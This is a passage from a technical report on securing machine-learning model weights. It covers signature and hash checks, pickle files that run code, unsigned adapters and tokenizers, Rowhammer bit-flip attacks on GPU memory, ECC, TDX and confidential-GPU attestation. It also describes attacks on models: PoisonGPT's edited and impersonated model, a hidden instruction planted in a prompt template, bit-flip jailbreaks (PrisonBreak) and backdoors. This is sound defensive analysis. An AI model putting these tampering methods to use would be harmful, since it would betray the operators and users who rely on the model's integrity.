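Published figures suggest that this assumption is reasonable, though some imply slower hashing. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 50 to 100 seconds for the 140 GB model. They also say that a 100 GB model can take several minutes, which would be slower.

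Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an older language model that took up 8.6 GB in their tests. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. The time also depends on the hash function, because current Intel and AMD processors have instructions that speed up SHA-256.

A processor can also hash several files at once. Eight cores at 2 GB per second each could finish in about 9 seconds if the drives could deliver 16 GB per second, but in practice the drives may be slower. Even seven minutes is a small delay for a server that loads a model once and runs for weeks, but it is harder to accept for a service that keeps starting new servers to meet demand.

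### Hashing on the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage loads weights faster by sending them straight from the drive to the GPU instead of through main memory. Software on the main processor hashes data in main memory, so a company that checks weights there must either give up the direct path or read the files twice, once to check them and once to load them. An attacker can change the files between the two reads. Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU would avoid both problems.

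Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, hashes a model's weights with a Merkle tree, using many GPU threads to hash different blocks in parallel. The layers of a model are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous area first would double the memory required, so the best version of Sentry hashes them where they are. For GPT2-XL, it needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

On a workstation GPU, this version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor check, with the largest gain for SHA3. The SHA-256 versions ranged from 1.1 to 30 times as fast. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times the processor's speed with SHA-256.

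These results have limits:

- The processor in the comparison had 64 cores but hashed the data as one sequential stream. A check that used many cores would probably narrow the gap.
- The largest model had 1.6 billion weights, about 2 per cent of 70 billion.
- GPUDirect ran in a compatibility mode that still passes data through main memory, so the tests did not measure the direct path.
- Sentry copies the private key to GPU memory when it signs. A publisher who wants to keep the key in hardware should use Sentry only for hashing.

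Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 code for Intel GPUs. They connected it to PyTorch, a common framework for running models, and to Atlas, a tool that records how a model was made. They say their approach cuts signing time from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings, and the paper's "Performance Results" section is empty.

They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They give the speed of the connection to the GPU as 32 GB per second, at which moving a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. The claim could therefore hold only for data already in GPU memory. Hardware evidence that the check ran properly would require TDX Connect, which they treat as a future addition.

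### The gap between checking and use

Spoczynski and Melara aim to prevent a model from being changed between checking and use, but their sample PyTorch code still allows this. It reads the file, hashes the contents on the GPU and then opens the file again by name to load it. An attacker who replaces the file between the two reads can get unchecked weights into the model. If the caller supplies no signers' keys, the code also reports the file as verified without comparing its hash with anything.

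The first mistake is easy to make in any loader. Many loaders also use memory mapping, in which the operating system reads each part of a file only when the program needs it, so a change made after the check can still reach the model.

The simplest remedy is to read the file once into memory that other programs can't write to, hash it there, and build the model from the same bytes. Linux's fs-verity feature makes a file read-only and uses a Merkle tree to check each block as the system reads it. Neither method works if the attacker controls the kernel.

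GPU hashing closes the gap only if the GPU keeps the bytes it has checked. For a model too large for GPU memory, Spoczynski and Melara suggest loading and hashing one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each. The GPU then has to load each piece again to use it, which reopens the gap. Splitting the model across several GPUs avoids this, because each can hash its own share and keep it. None of these methods detects a change to the weights after loading.

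### Model files that run code

Google (2025) warns that models sometimes come with "arbitrary code". The best-known case is pickle, a Python format that many older models use. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data, and these can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore install malware, so the loader must check the signature before opening the file. *Models Are Codes* (2024) set out to measure malicious code in models on public hubs.

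A correct signature doesn't make a pickle file safe, because the publisher's own machine might have been infected. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a company's loading policy could ban the format. A common alternative, safetensors, holds only the numbers and their names, types and shapes. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default restricted pickle files to plain data. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file get around it.

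Hubs often offer the same model in both safetensors and pickle formats, so a loader set to use safetensors should not fall back to pickle if a file is missing. Some models also need Python files that define an unusual network structure. A company should review these files before signing them, as it would any other program.

### Unsigned adapters and settings

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour for a particular task. A company might use one signed base model with a dozen adapters. If it doesn't sign the adapters, an attacker can replace one without invalidating the base model's signature.

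Small text files can matter as much. Swapping the tokenizer's entries for "approve" and "reject" could reverse the loan model's written decisions. The configuration may also include a prompt template, where an attacker could add a hidden instruction. The manifest should cover all these files. If the base model and the adapter come from different publishers, both signatures may be genuine even though nobody has tested the two together. The company should test the combination and sign its own manifest for it.

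According to Sigstore's documentation, the signing program ignores files belonging to Git, a system for tracking changes, and IBM's instructions explicitly exclude some of them. Excluding files that the loader never opens is harmless, but a careless exclusion could leave a file that it does open unsigned. The Coalition suggests that hubs could reject a model containing files that its manifest does not list, and a loader can apply the same rule.

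### PoisonGPT and the limits of a signature

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security, which was promoting its own tool for tracing models, published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Mithril edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

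A loader that required EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the edited model, but one that accepted any valid signature might have loaded it, because the impostor could have signed it under the misspelt name. The OMS program therefore requires the user to specify whose signature to expect.

The signature would not have helped if someone with signing authority at EleutherAI had released the edited model, and signing does not help against a backdoor learned in training. The Coalition acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that publishers also sign claims about their models, such as test scores, so that users know who made each claim. A signed ToxiGen score would not have revealed the false answer about the moon, because both versions of GPT-J-6B score almost the same.

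## Keeping weights unchanged in memory

The hash check at loading does not detect later changes to the weights in memory. A server may use the same copy for weeks, and most software never compares it with the file again, so an altered copy can cause wrong answers until someone reloads the model.

A worn chip or a stray particle of radiation can cause memory errors without an attacker. In a Rowhammer attack, a program causes such errors deliberately, disturbing the memory chip until some bits in the weights change, even though it has no permission to write to them.

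### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point (FP16), which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent field holds the true exponent plus 15. For 0.5, or 2⁻¹, the field therefore holds 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips change the same weight much less:

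| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Fourth-highest fraction bit | 0.53125 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit multiplies most of these weights by 65,536 and turns those of magnitude 1 or more into infinity or an invalid number.

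Models compressed to 8-bit integers are less fragile, because flipping one bit can change a weight by at most half its range. But a group of integers normally shares a floating-point scaling factor, and a flip in that factor would change every weight in the group.

### How Rowhammer works

Main memory and GPU memory are usually DRAM, which holds each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the memory has to refresh every row many times a second because the charge leaks. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program needs access only to its own memory to do this, so it may change data that belongs to someone else.

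Bit flips are easier to cause in newer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which flips began after about 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect rows a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly overloaded them.

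### Attacks on model weights

Some researchers simulate bit flips in software, where they can change any bit in the model, and measure the effect. According to Lin and colleagues, Terminal Brain Damage, a 2019 simulation, found that one flip could cut a model's accuracy by up to 99 per cent and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. A real attacker using Rowhammer can flip only cells that happen to be weak, so they also have to get a suitable weight into one of those cells.

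Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan tackled this problem on ordinary CPU memory in *DeepHammer* (2020). Their program searched for the shortest sequence of bit flips that would ruin a model, using only bits that the attacker could flip in practice. The models had integer weights, and ruining one usually took several flips, but the attack could reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

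GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. Hammering four banks, the blocks that make up a memory chip, produced eight bit flips. The researchers then used four of these, one at a time, against five image classifiers with FP16 weights.

Two of the four flips changed the top exponent bit. Either one reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. The other two changed fraction bits and barely affected accuracy.

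These are the worst results from 50 attempts per flip, with a different weight in the weak cell each time. The attempts took about half an hour per model. With one of the damaging flips, it took eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99 per cent of the model's accuracy. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, error correction had to be off, and the victim had to use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. The attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the eight flips landed on the weights' top exponent bit. The researchers expected a longer search to find one that did.

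The damage is also too crude for an attacker who wants the model to look normal, as the man who replaced the loan model did. People soon notice a classifier that is right less than once in a thousand times. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to add backdoors, but they did not try this on the GPU.

### Attacks on the GPU's page tables

In 2026, three teams published attacks called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. The attacks target page tables, the records that determine which memory each program on the GPU may use. An attacker who corrupts an entry can gain access to the page tables themselves and then to the rest of the GPU's memory. The attacker could then write any weights without further hammering, so these attacks suit subtle tampering better than GPUHammer does. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach can degrade a model's accuracy and steal cryptographic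 keys.

All three attacks can also spread from the GPU to the main processor's memory and take over the whole machine. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GDDRHammer works only if the IOMMU (VT-d on Intel machines) is off, which is the default BIOS setting. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The compromised GPU writes corrupted data to buffers it is allowed to use, and the data trigger bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

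In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare these attacks with their newer one, which concentrates more of its accesses on the rows beside the target. All counts are for memory with error correction off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
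| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |

On the A6000, GPUHammer could flip about one bit in 500 million and GPUThor about one in 75,000, so an attacker targeting a particular weight now has far more weak cells to choose from. The earlier counts are less certain, since TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer instead of 94.8.

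Cheaper cards are vulnerable too. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped bits on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Schneier on Security reports 1,171 bit flips on that card, compared with 202 on the workstation card.

GPUThor produced no bit flips on several other NVIDIA cards, including the A10, A30, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. GPUHammer also produced none on the A100, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses stacked chips. These cards may resist Rowhammer, or they may need a different pattern of accesses. Neither team lists the H100 among the cards it tested.

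### Single flips in language models

The five classifiers in GPUHammer are much smaller than current language models. But floating-point numbers work the same way in both, so one enormous weight could plausibly ruin a language model's output too. The effect would depend on which weight changed and how later layers processed the result.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer requests that it would normally refuse. The 2025 paper *PrisonBreak*, by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, claims in its title that this takes "at Most Twenty-Five Targeted Bit-flips". That is a tiny fraction of the bits in a model with billions of weights, but an attacker has to flip those particular bits without doing other damage. Lining up 25 chosen bits with weak memory cells is much harder than waiting for one damaging flip anywhere in the model. Readers of claims about one flip or 25 should check whether the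 researchers changed the bits in software or by hammering real memory, and whether error correction was on.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that the hardware uses to detect and correct errors. The A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct any single bit flip in those 16 bytes and detect any two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

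ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the A6000's 48 GB of memory, or 3 GB. In Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Many systems with GDDR6 cards therefore run without ECC. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 have some error correction built into their memory chips and switched on by default.

ECC works well against accidental faults and would have corrected GPUHammer's single flips. In its notice on GPUHammer, AMD says ECC on its own GDDR6 cards will either fix or report such corruption. GPUThor has since shown that the same claim would be too optimistic for some NVIDIA cards. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places on four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did.

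The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered the A6000 again. About once an hour, the card detected an error it could not correct, which stopped every program running there until someone reset the card. If each recovery took 18 minutes, the card would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. A company worried about tampering would rather have a crash than a wrong answer, but it may not be able to tolerate a crash every hour.

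Lin and colleagues also used GPUThor to take full control of a machine with ECC on. Preparation took four days and the final stage less than two minutes. When they flipped two bits, the GPU detected the error, which left them about 10 milliseconds before it stopped their program, and the attack worked only with the IOMMU off. With three flipped bits, the GPU reported no error and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. These attacks changed page tables, but three flips in a weight could also go unreported.

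NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, which gives 15 November as the release date for the attack code. OSG (2026), a US network for sharing research computers, passed on NVIDIA's advice, telling its members to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, review who shares each GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update fully solves the problem on its own.

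Monitoring can also miss an attack. On the cards that GPUThor affected, the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and it doesn't include errors that the hardware fails to detect.

### Encryption, device isolation and TDX

Total Memory Encryption (TME) hides the contents of main memory from a thief, and Intel says it can also hide them from someone who probes the wires to the memory. TME can't detect changes to the data because it stores nothing the processor could use to check them.

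TME encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight FP16 weights. If one stored bit flips and ECC does not repair it, the whole block decrypts to random values, and the processor uses them without raising an error. The attacker can't choose the new values, which makes subtle tampering much harder. But random FP16 values are often very large, and there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the eight weights will be invalid or have an absolute value of 1,024 or more. A single flip is therefore more likely to ruin the model with TME than without it.

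Encryption also depends on the block's address in memory, so a block an attacker moves elsewhere decrypts to nonsense. This is why Intel says TME helps against such attacks, but again the processor gives no warning.

VT-d keeps rogue devices away from weights in main memory, but it can't prevent Rowhammer, because the attacking program accesses only memory it is allowed to use. It doesn't control a GPU's access to its own memory, but it can make it harder for an attacker who has taken over the GPU to reach the rest of the machine, so it is worth turning on. It also doesn't protect against a device on the memory bus, a threat that matters more for cloud servers.

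On servers with TDX, the processor can check the memory of a confidential virtual machine for changes. In the stronger of TDX's two modes, every 64 bytes of data have a 28-bit authentication code, which the processor checks when it reads the data. If the check fails, the processor reports an error and does not use the altered weight. A random change would pass the check about once in 268 million times. The weaker mode records only whether the data belong to a confidential virtual machine, so it can block other software but would not detect a flipped bit. Customers can ask the cloud provider which mode a server uses.

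### Rehashing weights while the model runs

The most direct way to detect altered weights is to hash them again while the model is running. Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a defence that other researchers have proposed, but they did not test it. A server could do it as follows:

1. After verifying the files and loading the model, the loader hashes the arrays of weights in memory. The file's own hash may not be usable because loaders often convert or rearrange the weights.
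2. The loader sends these hashes to another machine, where malware on the server can't change them.
3. A background program hashes the arrays again at regular intervals and sends the results for comparison.
4. If a hash differs, the server stops answering and an operator saves the evidence. The operator then reloads the model from the signed files, preferably on another card, because the same weak cell could flip again.

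At 2 GB per second, hashing a 140 GB model once an hour would take about 2 per cent of one processor core's time. If the weights are on a GPU, it is better to hash them on the GPU, as Sentry does, because this avoids copying them back to main memory, though it leaves less GPU time for running the model. The program can also spread the work over time by checking one layer at a time.

The interval between checks determines how much harm an altered model can do. A service that answers 50 requests per second and checks its weights once an hour could give up to 180,000 answers from altered weights before a check detected the change. Asking the model a few test questions with known answers every minute would much sooner reveal a collapse in accuracy like the ones GPUHammer caused, but would probably miss a small, deliberate change.

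Rehashing is harder during training because the weights change at every step. If several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the training program can compare the copies' hashes after each update. This check doesn't work if each GPU holds a different part of the model, because there is no second copy to compare.

An attacker who controls the kernel or the GPU's page tables could give the checking program a clean copy of the weights while the model uses an altered one. Rehashing also doesn't cover the model's intermediate results, but a bit flip in those results usually affects only the answer in progress.

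### What applies to a vPro PC and what to a GPU

The integrated graphics and the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for running models, generally have no large memory of their own. They read the weights from the PC's main memory, so the defences for main memory apply to those weights. A separate graphics card keeps its weights in its own memory, which Intel's Total Memory Encryption (TME) does not encrypt.

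| Defence | vPro PC: main processor, integrated graphics, NPU | Workstation GPU with GDDR6 | Data-centre GPU with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Uncommon in laptops, available on some workstations | Available on many cards, often off | Standard |
| TME | Hides the weights but does not detect changes | No effect on GPU memory | No effect on GPU memory |
| VT-d | Blocks unauthorised devices | Limits the GPU's access to main memory | Limits the GPU's access to main memory |
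| TDX memory integrity | Probably unavailable | Does not cover GPU memory | Does not cover GPU memory |
| Periodic rehashing | Possible in software | Possible in software | Possible in software |

Integrated graphics can also be used to attack memory. Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 attack called Grand Pwning Unit, in which researchers used a phone's integrated graphics to hammer the main memory it shared with the processor. That memory was an older type than current vPro PCs use, but researchers have also flipped bits in DDR5, the type in many newer PCs, despite the error correction inside its chips.

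### Easier ways to change the weights

Rowhammer should be a low priority for most owners, because malware with administrator rights, or an insider with write access to storage, can replace a model file in seconds and choose exactly how the new model behaves. Before GPUThor appeared, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer in real attacks.

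The risk is greater where strangers can run programs on the same GPU, as on a university cluster or a cloud service that rents out slices of GPU time. An attacker there may have no access to the victim's files, but Rowhammer could let them bypass the normal separation between users. OSG advises its members to deal first with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards.

A customer can avoid most of this risk by renting a whole GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature also helps because it gives each user separate memory channels. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the whole card belongs to one confidential virtual machine. Lin and colleagues say both arrangements prevent GPUHammer's attack on another customer's data. A customer who has to share a GDDR6 card should ask the provider whether ECC is on and whether another customer can turn it off. The GPUThor researchers rented three of their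 four cards from a cloud provider that offered no way to turn ECC on.

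## Running a model in a trusted execution environment and releasing its keys

Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers' programs away from the weights, but the cloud operator still controls the machine. If the lender moves its loan model to a rented GPU server, the operator's administrators, or someone who has taken over their accounts, could copy or change the weights in memory. Encrypting the files before upload doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the lender can withhold the decryption key until the server has shown that its hardware will block the operator's access to the weights.

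### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure. For the lender, it would go like this:

1. The lender builds and signs a disk image with an operating system, the model server and a program that collects evidence. It encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, along with a policy on which machines may receive it.
2. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode, assigns it to a virtual machine and starts the lender's image as a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.
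3. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts. NVIDIA's driver inside it sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
4. A verifier sends a nonce. The virtual machine returns a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU, both tied to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the reports with its reference values and the lender's policy.
6. If both pass, the key service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
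7. The model server decrypts the weights in protected memory, copies them to the GPU and starts accepting requests.

The first step should use authenticated encryption, so that decryption fails if anyone has changed the file. An attacker could still substitute an older encrypted file, so the loader also has to check the signed manifest and the minimum version.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service of this kind for a public language model with a private adapter. It runs on the main processor, without a GPU. Before sending anything to the machine, the adapter's owner checks it to protect the adapter, and the client checks it to protect the questions. When the researchers altered the application or the boot parameters, the check failed before either side released its secret. Their loader also builds the model from the same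 bytes it verified.

### How TDX and SEV-SNP measure a virtual machine

A hypervisor must create a TDX virtual machine through the TDX module, which is Intel-signed code that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot access. Before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, the module hashes the memory that the host has filled. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a key that the host cannot read.

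| Part of the evidence | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A hash of the initial memory, usually the virtual machine's own firmware | Altered virtual firmware |
| Four runtime registers | Hashes that software adds during start-up and later, such as those of the kernel and its settings | An altered kernel or boot parameter |
| Report data | 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine chooses, such as a hash of the nonce and a public key | An old report, or a connection that ends somewhere else |
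| Platform details | Versions of the processor's firmware and the TDX module, and whether debugging is on | A host with known flaws, or a virtual machine that the host can inspect |

The runtime registers work like those in a TPM. The report data let the key service verify where its connection ends. Li et al. tie the report to the public key of the encrypted connection, so anyone who intercepts the connection and presents a different public key will fail the check.

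Only the same processor can check the module's report, so a small Intel program in an SGX enclave on the server checks it and signs it with a key that outsiders can verify. The signed report is called the quote. This is why Lenovo's instructions for setting up TDX on its servers include switching on SGX. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, so later servers will presumably need another way to sign quotes.

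The launch measurement does not cover the disk, so without a further check the operator could change the model server stored there without changing the quote. One remedy is to put the root hash of a Merkle tree for the disk in the kernel's boot parameters, which the measurement registers do cover. The kernel can then reject any block that doesn't match.

SEV-SNP does the same job with different parts. A security coprocessor in the AMD chip manages the encryption keys, measures the initial memory and signs the report itself. The main processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and stops the host from writing to pages it doesn't own. An SEV-SNP report has a launch measurement and 64 bytes of report data but no runtime registers, so the kernel's hash has to go into the initial memory or into a TPM simulated inside the virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell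 and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists plain SEV as the minimum for an AMD host but recommends SEV-SNP, because it also protects against changes to memory. The lender needs that protection, so its minimum is SEV-SNP.

### Why the verifier needs a report from the GPU

A processor's quote covers the virtual machine and the platform under it, but not the GPU, which holds the weights most of the time. An operator could start the lender's exact image, get a valid quote, and attach a GPU that has confidential mode off or runs outdated firmware. If nothing checked the GPU, the model server would copy the weights to a card where the host can read and change them.

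A GPU report is also insufficient by itself, because a genuine GPU in confidential mode could be attached to an ordinary virtual machine that the operator controls. The driver, which is part of the lender's measured image, links the CPU and GPU by exchanging keys with the GPU's firmware over SPDM, the protocol that devices use to report their measurements. Programs can use the GPU only after it has passed attestation. Putting the same nonce in the CPU and GPU reports does not prove that the two chips work together. A later section describes how attackers have relayed genuine reports from other machines.

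NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign its measurements. In confidential mode, the GPU closes its debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. It also turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. A production service's policy should reject GPUs in this mode.

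The GPU doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, so protecting the weights there depends on the hardware blocking access. On eight-GPU Hopper servers (the H100 and H200), data also travel between the GPUs unencrypted, so the lender has to trust the switches that connect them as well. Blackwell servers (the B200 and B300) encrypt this traffic.

### Encrypted buffers and TDX Connect

A GPU normally reads main memory directly, but a confidential virtual machine blocks every device from its private memory. Current systems therefore use a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them and writes them to the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks and decrypts it, and stores the weights in its own memory. The GPU returns results the same way.

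The host can also read the buffer, but the buffer contains only ciphertext. Each message carries an authentication tag, so if the host changes a message, decryption fails with an error instead of producing altered weights. Both ends also count the messages, which prevents the host from replaying an old one.

The protection is incomplete. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside security study of NVIDIA's design, found that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's firmware but not the data that organise the command queue. The study calls the design a major step forward but adds that NVIDIA's proprietary components make it hard to analyse.

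TDX Connect replaces the buffer. Once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts the link. Besides the Xeon 6 processor and updated software described earlier, TDX Connect needs a Blackwell GPU with matching firmware and driver. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through.

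Support for TDX Connect has been slow to arrive. In 2025 Intel thought the operating-system software would probably come later that year, but it was still showing TDX Connect as a preview at NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* (2026) describes even NVIDIA's next generation of servers as using an encrypted bounce buffer. TDX Connect has also had flaws. One, listed in an Intel advisory about Xeon 6 processors, could help an attacker with high privileges on the host, the kind of attacker TDX is supposed to keep out. For now, a customer should plan for the buffer and treat TDX Connect as a later improvement.

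### NVIDIA's figure of 98 per cent

NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tested one model, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights, on an HGX B300 server under TDX. The prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the answers were 1,024 tokens long, and the server handled 4 to 256 requests at once.

NVIDIA's own table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across 14 combinations, with an average of about 3.9 per cent. Only two combinations reached 98 per cent of normal throughput. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but the table doesn't include it.

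The software was a version of the model server SGLang that NVIDIA had helped adapt to confidential mode. NVIDIA ran the baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which is meant to speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the gap between confidential mode and a fully tuned ordinary server might be larger.

Most other measurements also show that the performance loss can be small, but only with the right software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same physical server with confidential mode on and off. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) covers several model servers, though most of its figures come from a single run. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss.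 *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) covers the older H100.

| Measured by | GPU | Model or software | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen 3.5, adapted SGLang | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Well-configured software | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Stock software | 30–40% penalty |
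| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, standard vLLM, 8 requests at once | 11–22% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM, 1–32 requests at once | 49–118% more time per token |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models | 4–8% lower throughput |

Verma and Drean also reduced the extra time per token to about 1 per cent using software adapted to confidential mode. A company that moves its existing vLLM service into confidential mode unchanged should expect overhead closer to the middle rows of the table than to NVIDIA's figure, and should measure its own workload before deciding how many GPUs to rent.

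Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights on Intel processors under TDX and SGX, without a GPU, and argue that this is sometimes cheaper or more secure than using a confidential GPU. Li and colleagues report that their service took only about 0.9 per cent longer than plain inference. But they ran both inside the same TDX virtual machine, so the figure measures the time added by their service's extra steps, not by TDX.

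### What slows down

In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at its usual speed, but moving data and commands in and out causes delays, particularly for four kinds of traffic.

The processor sends the GPU a command to run each small program, known as a kernel, and producing one token can take hundreds or thousands of kernels. Verma and Drean found that issuing a command on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 outside it. If a server sent 500 commands one by one and no other work overlapped with the delay, confidential mode would add about 9 milliseconds per token. Recording the whole sequence on the GPU as a CUDA graph and replaying it with one command avoids most of this delay. Running vLLM without CUDA graphs added another 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

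After each token, the GPU copies a few bytes back to the processor, which normally prepares the next step in the meantime. In confidential mode, the processor can be forced to wait for the copy, leaving the GPU idle between steps. The adapted versions of SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM move this wait to a separate thread so that the processor can keep preparing the next step.

For large transfers, the usual fast method of copying from main memory to the GPU fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. A 140 GB model would take 13 to 35 seconds to copy instead of 2.5. The ordinary method, which is slower in normal use, reached 15 GB per second and would take about 9 seconds. The delay matters mainly for a server that keeps switching between models.

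**Exchanges between GPUs.** A model split across several GPUs has to combine partial results many times per token, and on Blackwell each exchange takes an extra 10 to 15 microseconds in confidential mode. This mode also stops the switch between the GPUs from adding up results, because the switch is not trusted with unencrypted data. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59 per cent of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46 per cent on eight.

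Many of these overheads add a fixed amount of time to each step, so they slow the GPU proportionally less when it has more to do. Adding 5 milliseconds makes a 10-millisecond step 50 per cent longer, but if a larger batch makes the step 50 milliseconds long, the increase is only 10 per cent. Verma and Drean's results with vLLM follow this pattern. In NVIDIA's results for short prompts, however, the loss rose from 2.0 per cent with 4 requests to 7.5 per cent with 128. Asad and Grunseid suggest a possible explanation: a second overhead depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend on encrypted exchanges with one another.

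### Who runs the verifier

The operator shouldn't run the verifier or the key service, because its administrators could then approve a false report or release the key directly, and the lender would again have to trust the operator.

Intel and NVIDIA offer their own verifiers. Intel Trust Authority checks TDX quotes, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks GPU reports. The security company CENSUS used both when it examined TDX servers with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Relying on these services takes little work, but new servers can't get their keys while either one is down.

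A company can also use a specialist supplier. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* pairs the design with Fortanix, which provides the verifier and the key service, either online or on the customer's premises. The worked example uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP, so a company that wants TDX will have to do more of the testing itself.

The lender could also run its own verifier, so that nobody else could approve a machine. It would then have to keep up with new reference values and revoked certificates from both chip makers. A site without an internet connection needs copies of the GPU's reference values in advance.

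### What the release policy should require

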